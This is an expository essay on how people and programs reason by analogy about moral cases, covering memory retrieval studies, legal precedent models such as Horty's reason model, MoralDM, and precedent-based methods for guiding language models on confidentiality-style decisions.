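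The first step ignores who did what to whom. "The employer asked about the patient" and "the patient asked about the employer" produce the same list. In a made-up example, a description of the father's request contains "asks", "pays" and "tells" once each and "family member" twice. A stored patient conversation that contains the three verbs once each scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A stored chat about a family holiday, with "asks" and "pays" once each and "family member" three times, scores 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. The patient conversation matches the request's structure better, but the program discards it before comparing any structures.

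MAC/FAC retrieved the four kinds of story in the same order as people did. The researchers wrote the descriptions of the stories by hand, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a large memory would plausibly need a first search that takes little computation, and such a search is likely to miss structure.

### Near and far transfer

Applying what one has learned to a new case in a similar setting is called near transfer, and applying it in a very different setting is called far transfer. There is no sharp line between them. For someone who learned from the patient conversations, a landlord who asks about a tenant's diagnosis would be a fairly near case, and the father who wants his daughter's message would be a further one.

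Far transfer often fails because people don't retrieve the right comparison, rather than because they can't map it onto the new problem. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Mark Keane that paired the radiation problem with either a story about a surgeon or the one about the general. People retrieved the surgeon's story much more often, but once they had the story and the problem in front of them, they mapped either story equally well.

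Near transfer can also go wrong, because a case can resemble the new one on the surface and still be the wrong comparison. Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability, each through a different story line, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Compared with test problems that had a new story line, those with a familiar one were easier if they required the principle people had learned with that story, and harder if they required another principle. Expertise helps mostly after a case has come to mind. Laura Novick found that expert mathematicians, like novices, often began by recalling a problem that was similar only on the surface, but the experts rejected it more quickly.

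### Learning by comparison

If specific cases are hard to retrieve, storing the general pattern instead might help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to extract the pattern from a single story by having them summarize it, stating the underlying principle, or showing them a diagram of the principle. None of these methods helped much.

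A second story with the same structure did help. When people described how two such stories were alike, they often worked out the schema without being asked, and those with better schemas were more likely to solve the new problem. The statements and diagrams, which had barely helped people with one story, were very useful when there were two. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people who had two stories did better than people who had one, both before and after a hint. But their own experiments, which extended this work, found limits to the benefit when time passed or the context changed between the stories and the problem.

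People learning to negotiate show similar results. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner gave teams two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Teams that compared the cases were more likely to use the strategy in a new negotiation than teams that analysed them one at a time. The latter did no better than teams with no training.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, repeated the exercise with 124 management consultants who averaged about 15 years of work experience. The two cases illustrated contingent contracts, agreements whose terms depend on a future event. For example, a buyer and seller who disagree about next year's sales could make the price depend on those sales. Half the consultants wrote about the parallels between the cases, and the other half about each case separately. In the negotiation that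 followed, 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Although the cases were on consecutive pages, only 17% of the consultants who studied them separately made any link between them.

The consultants also had to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Among those who had compared the cases, 35 out of 64 recalled one that fully fitted, compared with 21 out of 60 in the other group. This result helps to separate two explanations of why comparison helps. One is that people store a schema, which is easier to match with other cases because it has fewer irrelevant details. The other is that they learn to describe new cases differently. The second explanation can't account for old memories becoming easier to find, since people had stored them years before. Gentner and colleagues therefore conclude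 that people store schemas, though they think it highly likely that the way people describe new cases changes too.

Fine-tuning is arguably closer to the second process. It adjusts how a model responds to new text and doesn't necessarily create anything like a separate, stored pattern.

### Children, experts and names for relations

The tendency to focus on objects is strongest early in life. Even infants can notice a shared relation in simple tasks, according to Gentner, but young children often attend to eye-catching objects instead. Researchers disagree about why children grow out of this. They may learn more about the relevant relations, or they may get better at ignoring tempting objects. If the change comes from knowledge, a child should be able to reason by relations in a familiar subject long before doing so in an unfamiliar one, whereas better self-control should help in every subject.

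Having a word for a relation makes the relation easier to use. In one difficult task, a child sees a pair of identical shapes and then has to choose the identical pair from two pairs of new shapes, one identical and one not. Children do better at this once they have learned words for "same" and "different", and so do chimpanzees that have learned symbols for them. Adults are also more likely to retain a schema if it has a label. Labels may partly explain why experts are better at retrieving cases that share only relations, since learning a field involves learning its technical terms.

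"Breach of confidence" is a label of this kind. It applies equally to a clinic, a bank and an aunt, so someone who knows the term can use it to connect these cases even though they have no objects in common.

### Memory outside the laboratory

People seem to use analogies often in everyday life, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar argued that the experiments were artificial because the researchers chose what people had to memorize and recall. When Blanchette and Dunbar asked people to produce analogies to persuade someone, people came up with many more than in a memory task.

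But these people might have invented their analogies on the spot instead of retrieving them. To distinguish retrieval from invention, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino used popular films that people had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. As Gentner describes the study, people read about a situation with the same structure as one in a film and had to produce a persuasive analogy. 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't.

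So real memories also depend heavily on surface similarity. Still, 30% is well above the 12% for the story about Zerdia, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Surface similarity is also a better guide in ordinary life than in experiments that deliberately separate it from structure. Most things that look like a tiger are tigers, and most requests that look like a request for a diagnosis do raise a question of confidentiality. Surface similarity misleads people when a new setting breaks its usual connection to structure, as when a father's agent asks about the budget.

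### Four predictions for trained values

The four predictions below are inferences from these psychologists' results. None of the psychologists trained a language model or made predictions about one, and the predictions could fail because a network learns differently from a person.

1. **A trained value spreads first to cases that look like the training cases.** After the patient conversations, the household model should start refusing to give a diagnosis to a landlord before it starts withholding the daughter's message from her father. This follows from the reminding experiments, on the assumption that training spreads along the same kind of similarity that triggers human memory. The assumption may be wrong. If a model already represents the father and the employer in a similar way internally, the value could reach the father early, however different the two conversations look. Liu and colleagues'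 finding that the wording of two values barely predicts whether training on one shifts the other is a reason for doubt.

2. **Varied examples with a common structure spread a value further than many similar ones.** A few hundred conversations in which patients, tenants, pupils and bank customers confide something should do more for the daughter than the same number of extra patients. People, however, benefited from comparing cases and got little from merely reading them in turn, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ask a model to compare its examples. Variety could also help for a simpler reason, which is that a tenant's secret rules out the medical rule. An experiment would need to separate these, for instance by training one model on varied cases and another on the same cases with the parallels written out.

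3. **Stating the reason that the examples share widens the spread.** Adding "she told them this in confidence" to each refusal should help the model extend the value to the aunt. The 1983 results suggest a more specific version, in which a stated reason does little when the examples are all alike and much more when they vary.

4. **A model that can map a structure when asked may fail to bring it up unprompted.** Asked to compare the father's request with the employer's, the household model might explain perfectly well why they are alike, yet still send the message while drawing up the budget. A test that supplies both cases measures mapping, and the model's score could be high even if its retrieval is poor. To measure retrieval, researchers would have to give the model the task without mentioning confidentiality. If it failed, they could try again with a general reminder to check whether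 any of the information came from someone who expected it to stay private. Gick and Holyoak's students needed no more than that kind of hint.

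## What makes two moral cases alike

Suppose the hint works, and the household model recalls the patient conversations when the father's agent asks for the daughter's message. The model still has to determine whether the two cases are alike in a way that matters. Any two cases are alike in countless ways. Both of these requests, for example, are in English and concern an adult, and in both the person asking pays for something. The cases also differ in countless ways, so a moral analogy needs some account of which similarities and differences matter.

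### The violinist

One of the best-known analogies in modern moral philosophy comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). In it, you wake up connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and the violinist needs your kidneys for nine months. If you unplug yourself, he dies. Thomson expects you to find it outrageous that you should have to stay.

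Thomson uses this story in two ways, only one of which is an analogy. Her opponents argue that a fetus is a person, and that a person's right to life outweighs anyone else's right to decide what happens to their own body. Thomson grants the first claim for the sake of argument. The second implies that you must stay connected to the violinist, so if you may disconnect yourself, it is false. This use of the story is a counterexample, so it doesn't depend on the violinist resembling a fetus.

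It takes an analogy to reach a verdict on pregnancy itself. One way to lay it out is:

1. You may unplug yourself from the violinist.
2. You may do so because he needs your body to live and you never gave him a right to use it.
3. A fetus conceived through rape also needs the woman's body to live, and she never gave it a right to use it.
4. No difference between the cases matters enough to change the verdict.
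5. So the woman may end the pregnancy.

Premise 2 selects the likeness that counts, and premise 4 rules out every difference. Most of the argument since has been about premise 4.

| Claimed difference | Thomson's answer |
|---|---|
| You were kidnapped, but most pregnancies don't result from rape | How much right to life someone has shouldn't depend on how they were conceived |
| The woman knowingly risked pregnancy | Someone who opens a window, knowing that burglars exist, doesn't give a burglar the right to stay |
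| A mother has a special responsibility for her child | Parents take on that responsibility, for instance by bringing a baby home, and biology alone doesn't create it |
| Abortion is killing | Unplugging the violinist kills him too, but it isn't unjust, because he had no right to your kidneys |

Critics have replies to all of these. Many say that unplugging the violinist only lets his disease kill him, whereas abortion often kills the fetus directly. The burglar analogy is used to defend the violinist analogy, so it needs its own version of premise 4. Unlike a burglar, for example, a fetus can't leave and survive.

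Thomson also tests a feature by changing it and keeping the rest of the story the same. If the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, she thinks you ought to stay, and that refusing would be indecent. He still wouldn't have a right to your kidneys, so refusing wouldn't be unjust. The length of time therefore affects what you ought to do, but not what he has a right to. This method is a good way to find out what matters in one case, but it doesn't show that the same feature matters equally in another.

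### Casuistry

Casuistry is a method of settling hard moral cases by comparing them with clear ones. Catholic priests developed it for hearing confessions. It got a bad name in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding excuses for almost anything. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

A casuist starts from a paradigm case, where nearly everyone agrees on the verdict and a maxim such as "don't betray a confidence" plainly applies. The casuist then varies the circumstances, such as who is asking and what harm could follow, and orders the resulting cases by their distance from the paradigm. The maxim creates a presumption, which holds unless the circumstances defeat it. The further a case is from the paradigm, the less it takes to defeat the presumption.

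Lending at interest is one of Jonsen and Toulmin's historical examples. The paradigm of wrongful lending was charging interest to a poor neighbour who needed the money to eat. A merchant borrowing to finance a voyage wasn't in distress, and the lender gave up profits that the money could have earned elsewhere. Over several centuries casuists allowed interest in more and more cases like the merchant's, but they still condemned charging it to the poor neighbour.

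In the confidentiality example, the paradigm is the employer who asks for a diagnosis. The landlord's request is close to it, and the father's is further away. The case of a doctor who needs to know what an unconscious patient has taken is so far from it that the presumption against disclosure probably no longer holds. But this ordering assumes we can measure distance between cases. The father's request is also close to another paradigm, the scholarship fund checking a student's enrolment, where the presumption is that the college should answer. Jonsen and Toulmin left such conflicts to practical judgement, which they compared to a doctor's skill in diagnosis.

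### Agreement without a theory

Their confidence in that judgement came partly from their work in the 1970s with a US national commission on research with human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds. They could usually agree on what researchers should be allowed to do, but they gave different reasons.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since 1993 that much of law works through what he calls incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept a verdict, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a general theory. For example, an English court in 1945 had to decide who owned a brooch that a soldier had found on a window frame in a requisitioned house. Earlier courts had let a man keep banknotes he found on a shop floor, but had given gold rings found in the mud of a pool to the landowner. A libertarian and a utilitarian could both think the brooch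 was more like the banknotes, and the court ruled for the soldier.

Sunstein values such agreements because people who disagree deeply still have to live under the same laws. According to Caputo, Sunstein accepts that reasoning by analogy can lead the law away from what is morally right. Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, lists advantages that analogies have even if they aren't rationally compelling. For example, they draw on the work of many judges over time and keep legal change gradual. But these are advantages of a court system, and a single model that answers every household's request the same way wouldn't automatically share them.

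Such an agreement is also hard to extend. If one person holds the medical rule, another the consent rule and a third the power rule, all three would agree that the model should refuse the employer. They may not discover that their reasons differ until someone asks them about the daughter.

### Does relevance need a principle?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that judges need principles to get from old cases to new ones. As Caputo describes the procedure, the judge sets out several theories that might explain the earlier decisions and discards any that don't fit most of the important decisions. The judge then picks the remaining theory that shows the law in its best moral light. In *Bad beginnings*, Alexander (1996) goes further and calls analogical reasoning in law a fantasy.

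According to the objection, saying that the father is relevantly like the employer means that something they share makes it wrong to tell them. This is already a general claim, which applies to anyone with the same feature. Once we have this claim, we can apply it directly to the father without comparing him to the employer.

H.L.A. Hart, another legal philosopher, gave an example of how little a case can teach by itself. A man takes off his hat as he enters a church and expects his son to learn from his example. The boy can't tell from the act alone whether he should bare his head, use the same hand, or move at the same speed. Hart concluded that examples need rules to guide their interpretation. Dworkin thought the boy needs to understand courtesy, the value behind the practice, because courtesy may require something quite different in other settings. A model trained on thousands of refusals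 without the reasons for them is in much the same position as the boy.

Sunstein accepts much of this. He agrees that legal analogy depends on a principle that explains the source case, and that finding it is the hardest step. He denies only that the principle has to be deep, and thinks people can discover it while comparing the cases. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, argue that people perceive a similarity first, and that their knowledge, training and experience shape what they perceive. That is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't establish whether that similarity should count.

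Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, reject the demand for a principle. They argue that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case but not in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but it stops being one if you learn that the friend stole the book from a library. Similarly, the daughter's having spoken in confidence is normally a reason for silence, but it might not be one if she had confided a plan to rob her aunt's neighbour.

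Someone who believes in principles can write these exceptions into the principle. Particularists reply that the exceptions never end, and that anyone who knows which ones to add is already using the judgement that the principle was supposed to replace. But particularism also weakens analogy. If a feature's significance can change from case to case, the verdict on the employer can't establish the verdict on the father. Dancy holds that an earlier case shows how a feature can matter, but that it need not matter the same way in a new case.

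If there are principles, developers could try to write them down and check a model against them. If particularists are right, developers can only supply many cases and compare the model's verdicts with those of people who have good judgement.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers use cases and principles to correct each other. Nelson Goodman proposed this for the rules of logic, and John Rawls applied it to ethics under the name reflective equilibrium. You start with the moral judgements you are most confident of, made calmly and with knowledge of the facts, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and you continue until your judgements and principles fit together. In the wider version, they also have to fit your other beliefs, such as those about psychology or society.

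In Thomson's article, for example, the principle that everyone has a right not to be killed conflicts with her judgement that you may unplug yourself from the violinist. She keeps the judgement and considers changing the principle to a right not to be killed *unjustly*. She notes that this risks circularity, since we now need to know which killings are unjust. But the revised principle still includes a right not to be killed, is consistent with her judgement about the case, and makes clear what her opponents still have to prove.

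Two careful people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, which fits Joe Carlsmith's doubt that every moral concept has a single correct extension. The method also needs judgements that stay reasonably stable while someone works on them.

### How one verdict changes the next

Psychologists have tested this with trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway train is about to kill a group of people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop the train only by pushing a heavy person off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the train and disapprove of pushing the person.

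Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014, *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*) had people in Britain judge two such dilemmas, one after the other. The researchers added a third dilemma, called Rescue here, in which the bystander pushes three people off the track to safety and the train then kills someone further along. People rated whether the bystander should act, from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly yes). Each pairing had between 135 and 172 participants.

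| Dilemma | Paired with | Rating when first | Rating when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | Rescue | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| Rescue | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Push | Rescue | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Rescue | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |

Reading Push first made people much less willing to divert the train, but reading Switch first had no detectable effect on their view of pushing. This asymmetry is hard to explain by similarity alone, because the similarity between two cases is the same in both directions. Reading Rescue first may have made Switch look slightly better, though the evidence for that is weak.

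Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the transfer of verdicts between stories by the causal structure of each story. In Switch, the rescue and the death lie on separate causal paths. If the train broke down after changing tracks, the three and the one would all live. People can therefore focus on either the saving or the killing. In Push, the death is the means of rescue, so people can't trace the path to the rescue without passing through the death. A verdict transfers if the second story lets people focus on the same part as the first did, and if they would otherwise have judged the two stories differently.

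In another experiment, people rated each action on a scale from 1 (killing) to 6 (saving). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after Push, while the order hardly changed the rating for Push. So the first case seems to change how people describe the second, much as Chalmers and colleagues said comparison would.

Surface similarity had little influence. Push and Rescue both involve shoving people around a railway track, yet neither affected the other's ratings. The researchers also wrote pairs of dilemmas about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, and tested them on 532 people. When a dilemma like Switch followed one like Push, its rating fell by 0.55 points if both had the same setting and by 0.54 if the settings differed, based on averages of the published group means. These results are consistent with the studies of reminding, because people had just read the first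 dilemma and didn't need to retrieve it from memory.

A rival explanation is that people feel more certain about Push, and that verdicts near the middle of the scale have more room to move. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann raised the number of people saved to 1,000. Ratings for Push rose to 3.08, near the middle, and ratings for Switch rose to 4.94. Switch still fell, to 3.66, when it came after Push, and Push still didn't change significantly. But all these dilemmas were about life and death, and nobody knows whether requests for private information work the same way.

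### Are philosophers steadier?

Some philosophers answered early findings of this kind by pointing out that the participants were laypeople, a reply that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this defence by giving moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. All three groups showed order effects of similar size. Among the philosophers, 54% rated Switch and Push the same when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. Among non-academics, the figures were 53% and 68%.

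The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, and so would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, compared with 46% if they had read Push first. He suspects that philosophical skill in these cases is largely the ability to find principles that justify a verdict afterwards. A reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that particularists recommend working from verdicts to principles. Schwitzgebel answered that the verdicts themselves had been shaped by something the philosophers wouldn't endorse as a reason.

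The effect on principles did not hold up well in a larger study of 497 philosophers and 921 other people with graduate degrees, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Among the philosophers, 59% endorsed double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference well within chance. But the effect on verdicts was as strong as before. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and think about other versions of the case. They took about twice as long and were just as susceptible to order. Philosophers who said they were experts on these dilemmas, or already had a settled opinion, were just as susceptible too.

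### People's verdicts as a standard

Checking whether a model agrees with people is a natural way to test whether it has extended a value well, and these experiments suggest that the test works better for some cases than for others. People disapproved of Push whatever they had read before, so a model that recommends pushing disagrees with most of them. In Switch, reading order moved the average by almost a point on a six-point scale, to about the midpoint. A model could match the average from one order and still seem wrong to a researcher who had collected the other. Using ethicists' judgments instead of the public's wouldn't solve this problem.

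The problem can also get into training data. If the people who rate a model's answers always see a shocking case before an ambiguous one, the model may learn a verdict that depends partly on the order. Shuffling the cases would spread the effect out, but the average could hide that raters had no settled view.

Unstable first reactions might still settle after longer reflection. Someone who reads Push first may notice that diverting the train in Switch also kills someone. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about the order effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel didn't know what would happen, and pointed out that they might settle on the wrong answer.

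Researchers could at least measure how stable people's verdicts on the daughter's message are before using them to judge a model. They could ask one group about the father's request alone, a second group about it after the employer's request for a diagnosis, and a third about it after the scholarship fund's question to the college. If all three groups give much the same verdict, it is a reasonable standard for the model. If they don't, researchers should report the range and ask the model about the father's request in all three ways too.

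## Deciding by precedent, from legal models to AI alignment

Judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States extend past decisions to new cases, although they don't share a theory of what makes two cases alike. Under the doctrine of precedent, a decided case constrains later decisions. When a similar case comes up, a court can follow the precedent by deciding the same way, or distinguish it by pointing to a difference that justifies another result. Only some courts have the authority to overrule a precedent.

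Philosophers and computer scientists have turned these practices into explicit procedures, some exact enough to run as programs. Since 2023, a few researchers have tried similar procedures on language models.

### How a precedent constrains

Suppose a court refuses to let an employer see a diagnosis, citing the rule that nobody may disclose what they were told in confidence. A later court adds an exception for emergencies. If courts can change a rule whenever they dislike its result, it is hard to see how the rule constrains them.

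The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A.W.B. Simpson, answered that courts may rewrite a rule only under two conditions. The new rule must be narrower than the old one, and it must still give the original result in every earlier case that relied on the old rule. An exception for emergencies meets both conditions. An exception for anyone who needs the information fails the second if the employer needed the diagnosis to arrange cover for the patient's shifts. Replacing the rule with "nobody may pass on medical information" fails the first, because it would also protect a diagnosis the patient had posted online.

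The philosopher John Horty has offered a justification for these conditions, which can look arbitrary to a court that sees another way to improve a rule. Under his "reason model", a precedent records how a court ranked the reasons for and against its decision, and later courts have to keep to that ranking. Horty proved that this requirement constrains courts in the same way as Raz's conditions.

### Ranking reasons in the household

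Horty describes each case by its factors. A factor is a feature that always favours the same side. Four factors are enough for the confidentiality example:

- Confidence: the person told someone the information in confidence. This favours withholding it.
- Power: the asker has power over the person and could use the information against them. This also favours withholding.
- Need: the asker needs the information for a decision that is theirs to make. This favours disclosure.
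- Danger: someone may come to serious harm if the information stays private. This favours disclosure too.

A precedent consists of its factors, the decision, and the reason for it, which is one or more of the factors that favored the winning side. Suppose the household model has two precedents.

| Precedent | For withholding | For disclosing | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer asks for a diagnosis to arrange cover | confidence, power | need | withhold | confidence |
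| A doctor asks what an unconscious patient has taken | confidence | need, danger | disclose | danger |

Let *U* be the set of factors that the court gave as its reason, and *L* the set of all factors on the losing side. The decision ranks one set of factors, *V*, above another, *W*, whenever

*U* ⊆ *V* and *W* ⊆ *L*.

Any set of factors that includes the court's reason outranks any set drawn from the losing side's factors. The employer's case therefore ranks confidence above need, and the doctor's case ranks danger above confidence. A new decision is allowed only if adding its rankings to the old ones does not leave two sets each ranked above the other.

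In the father's request for his daughter's message, confidence and power weigh against disclosure, and need weighs in favor. Disclosing the message because he needs it would rank need above confidence and power together, and so also above confidence alone. But the decision in the employer's case ranked confidence above need, so the household model has to withhold the message.

If the daughter's agent asks for one of her father's messages, power is not a factor, but confidence still outranks need, so the household model must again withhold the message. This result depends on the court's reason for refusing the employer. If the court had refused because of power, or because of confidence and power together, the precedent would not settle the daughter's request. The patient conversations don't settle it either, because they include no reasons.

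Some theorists prefer an a fortiori model, which leaves out reasons. A precedent binds a court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won before. Under this rule, the employer's case would bind the household model when the father asks but not when his daughter does. This is a cautious way to read a record of refusals that gives no reasons, but it settles fewer new cases.

Suppose the daughter's message also mentions that she has fainted twice after taking pills to stay awake, and her father's agent asks for it. Confidence and power favour withholding, while need and danger favour disclosure. The doctor's case ranks danger above confidence, but the doctor had no power over the patient and the employer's case involved no danger, so neither case ranks danger against power. The precedents therefore allow either decision, but they limit the reasons for it. The household model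 can disclose the message because of danger, but not because of need alone. It can withhold the message because of the father's power, but not because of confidence alone.

Either decision becomes a precedent. If the household model discloses the message because of danger, it ranks danger above confidence and power combined. When an employer later asks about a patient who is in danger, the model will have to disclose in that case too. Many people would object that a father is likely to help his daughter, whereas an employer might dismiss the patient. They could distinguish the cases by adding a factor for whether the asker is likely to help, but Horty's procedure doesn't supply new factors, so someone has to notice that one is missing.

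Factors are also all-or-nothing, while power and danger come in degrees. In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty explains that when he first extended his model to degrees, it became equivalent to the version that ignores reasons. Roughly, every case has some value on every scale, so if a later case is even slightly weaker on one scale, the later court has a reason that the earlier court never weighed. Horty proposed a modification to prevent this.

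### Programs that argue and programs that decide

The idea of factors came from research on programs that construct legal arguments. The best known is HYPO, which Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s for disputes over trade secrets. It described cases by dimensions, features that can favour a side more or less strongly, such as the number of outsiders who had learned a company's secret. Later programs simplified many dimensions into factors.

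HYPO looked for stored cases that shared relevant dimensions with a new dispute and built a three-step argument from them. In one example, the defendant cites a case in which a company lost after revealing its secret to outsiders. The plaintiff replies that this company had told more outsiders than the plaintiff had, and cites another case in which a company had told even more and still won. The defendant then distinguishes the second case because the outsiders in it had agreed to keep the secret. HYPO could also invent hypothetical variations on a case to test an argument. It left the user to decide which side should win.

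MoralDM, the program that earlier left the dam shut, does make decisions, using both structural comparison with solved dilemmas and a set of fixed moral rules (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*). If only one method produces an answer, MoralDM adopts it. If the two disagree, it follows the rules.

In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people at the first camp would die. The rules identify a protected value because diverting the convoy would cause deaths. MoralDM then becomes less sensitive to numbers and treats the two outcomes as roughly equal, so it leaves the convoy on its route to avoid violating the protected value. Most people in the original study made the same choice.

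The analogical method reaches this answer through a stored dilemma about road safety. Moving money from one area to another would save 200 lives instead of 50, but the 50 people in the first area would die. MoralDM had decided not to move the money, and it applies the same decision to the convoy. When several stored dilemmas match well enough, it chooses the option that most of them support.

MoralDM gave the same answer as most people on all eight dilemmas in one test and on 11 of 12 in another. In the second test, the rules alone matched the majority on eight dilemmas, and analogy alone matched it on 11. For example, the program had no rule that Israelis might treat land as a protected value, but it reached the majority's answer by analogy with other dilemmas, such as one about a nature preserve.

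MoralDM improved as it stored more cases because it answered more often, not because it made fewer mistakes. When Dehghani and colleagues tested the analogical method with every possible library of one to seven solved dilemmas, the share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25% as the libraries grew, a change small enough to be chance.

### Stored cases or stored patterns

Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, point out that in many of the dilemmas available for such tests, the right answer is always to do nothing. The same seems true of the 12 dilemmas in MoralDM's second test, so a program could have scored well just by copying the answer from any stored case.

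They therefore used eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine restaurant guests. In the first version, someone can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the second, someone can throw a guest onto the bomb. People generally accept the first action and reject the second, much as they do with Switch and Push. For each dilemma, three of the other seven were good precedents and four were misleading.

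To make the program's memory more realistic, the researchers had it use MAC/FAC, the quick two-step search described earlier, instead of comparing a new dilemma with everything it had stored. They then compared keeping every solved dilemma separate with merging similar ones into generalizations. When it merges cases, the program records how often each fact occurs among them and ignores the rare ones in later comparisons. The resulting generalization, a mechanical version of a schema, drops details such as bombs and trolleys but keeps the relation between the harm and the rescue.

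With seven solved dilemmas to draw on, the program answered every new dilemma correctly when it reasoned from generalizations, but only 75% when it reasoned from individual cases. Using generalizations worked as well as comparing the new dilemma with every stored case, and required far less searching.

Oddly, the program that stored separate cases was more accurate with four cases than with seven, scoring close to 100%. In a supplement, Blass and Forbus explain that it retrieves at most three cases at a time and searches again only once. With four cases in memory, it gets through nearly all of them and usually reaches a good precedent. With seven, misleading cases can crowd the good ones out of the search results. Blass and Forbus expected accuracy to rise steadily in larger libraries but didn't test this.

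These results fit the finding that people transfer a solution better once they have formed a schema. Generalizations helped the program find the right precedent, but people had already specified which features mattered. Each stored dilemma came with an explanation of why its decision was right, and fixed rules had determined whether the harm was a means to the rescue. The program also rejected any inference that contradicted the known facts of the new dilemma, so when it failed, it gave no answer rather than a wrong one.

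### Precedents for language models

The older programs needed cases written in a formal language, but a language model can read them in ordinary prose, which makes it practical to collect many more precedents and apply them to new kinds of decisions.

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build such a collection, beginning with requests for legal advice. They gathered 33 starting cases, many from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company sells users' data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kind of response would be appropriate, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and what their choice depended on. For the game company, it depended partly on whether any users were children and where the company operated.

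The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite a case with one of these features changed. In three variations, for example, the advertisers in the games collect no data, collect data for themselves, or share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public correct the variations and rate how appropriate and how harmful each response would be.

Variations like these could separate the consent rule from the power rule. For instance, someone with no power over the patient could make the employer's request. But Feng and colleagues describe a way to collect precedents and don't measure its effect on a model. When Caputo wrote about the proposal in 2024, nobody had yet used it to train a model.

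In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) did measure an effect, using a three-step method they first proposed in 2023. First, a program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one, as measured by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A person or a language model then marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable. Finally, the decisions in the chosen precedents determine the new decision.

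They tested this on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove a comment in one of three communities on Reddit, a discussion site. The second was judging how toxic a social media post would seem to one of two groups of people, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared using precedents with applying the written guidelines for the same task. The table shows the advantage of precedents over guidelines, in percentage points of agreement with each group's actual decisions.

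| Group | When people decided | When a language model decided |
|---|---|---|
| People who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts and been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (could be chance) | 10.6 (could be chance) |

AmItheAsshole is a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents helped less there because its moderators are lenient even in doubtful cases.

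Precedents generally improved accuracy only when they were binding. After marking which cases applied, the human participants also gave their own verdicts, which could depart from the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not statistically significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. The participants were apparently better at recognizing a relevant precedent than at applying it. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with free verdicts 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines.

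These are large gains, but the precedents came from the same communities as the new cases, so the comparisons were between near cases, such as two comments on the same games forum. The experiment shows that precedents can convey a group's unwritten standards better than its guidelines do, but not whether precedents from clinics would help with a request from a father. It also tests comparison only while the language model is in use, since the model looked up its precedents without any change to its weights.

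Later systems break a case down before looking for precedents. ProEthica (Rauch and Weber, 2026), built for engineering ethics, uses a language model to extract nine kinds of component from a case description, including roles, obligations and constraints. Formal definitions restrict what may count as each kind. The program then looks for relevant earlier cases and compares the scenario with professional codes. This resembles the older method of describing cases by factors, except that a language model does the describing.

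### Combining principles and cases

Caputo connects such proposals to Dworkin and Sunstein's disagreement about whether judges need principles. He compares Dworkin's judge to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback from an AI that applies written principles. The case-based proposals resemble Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements.

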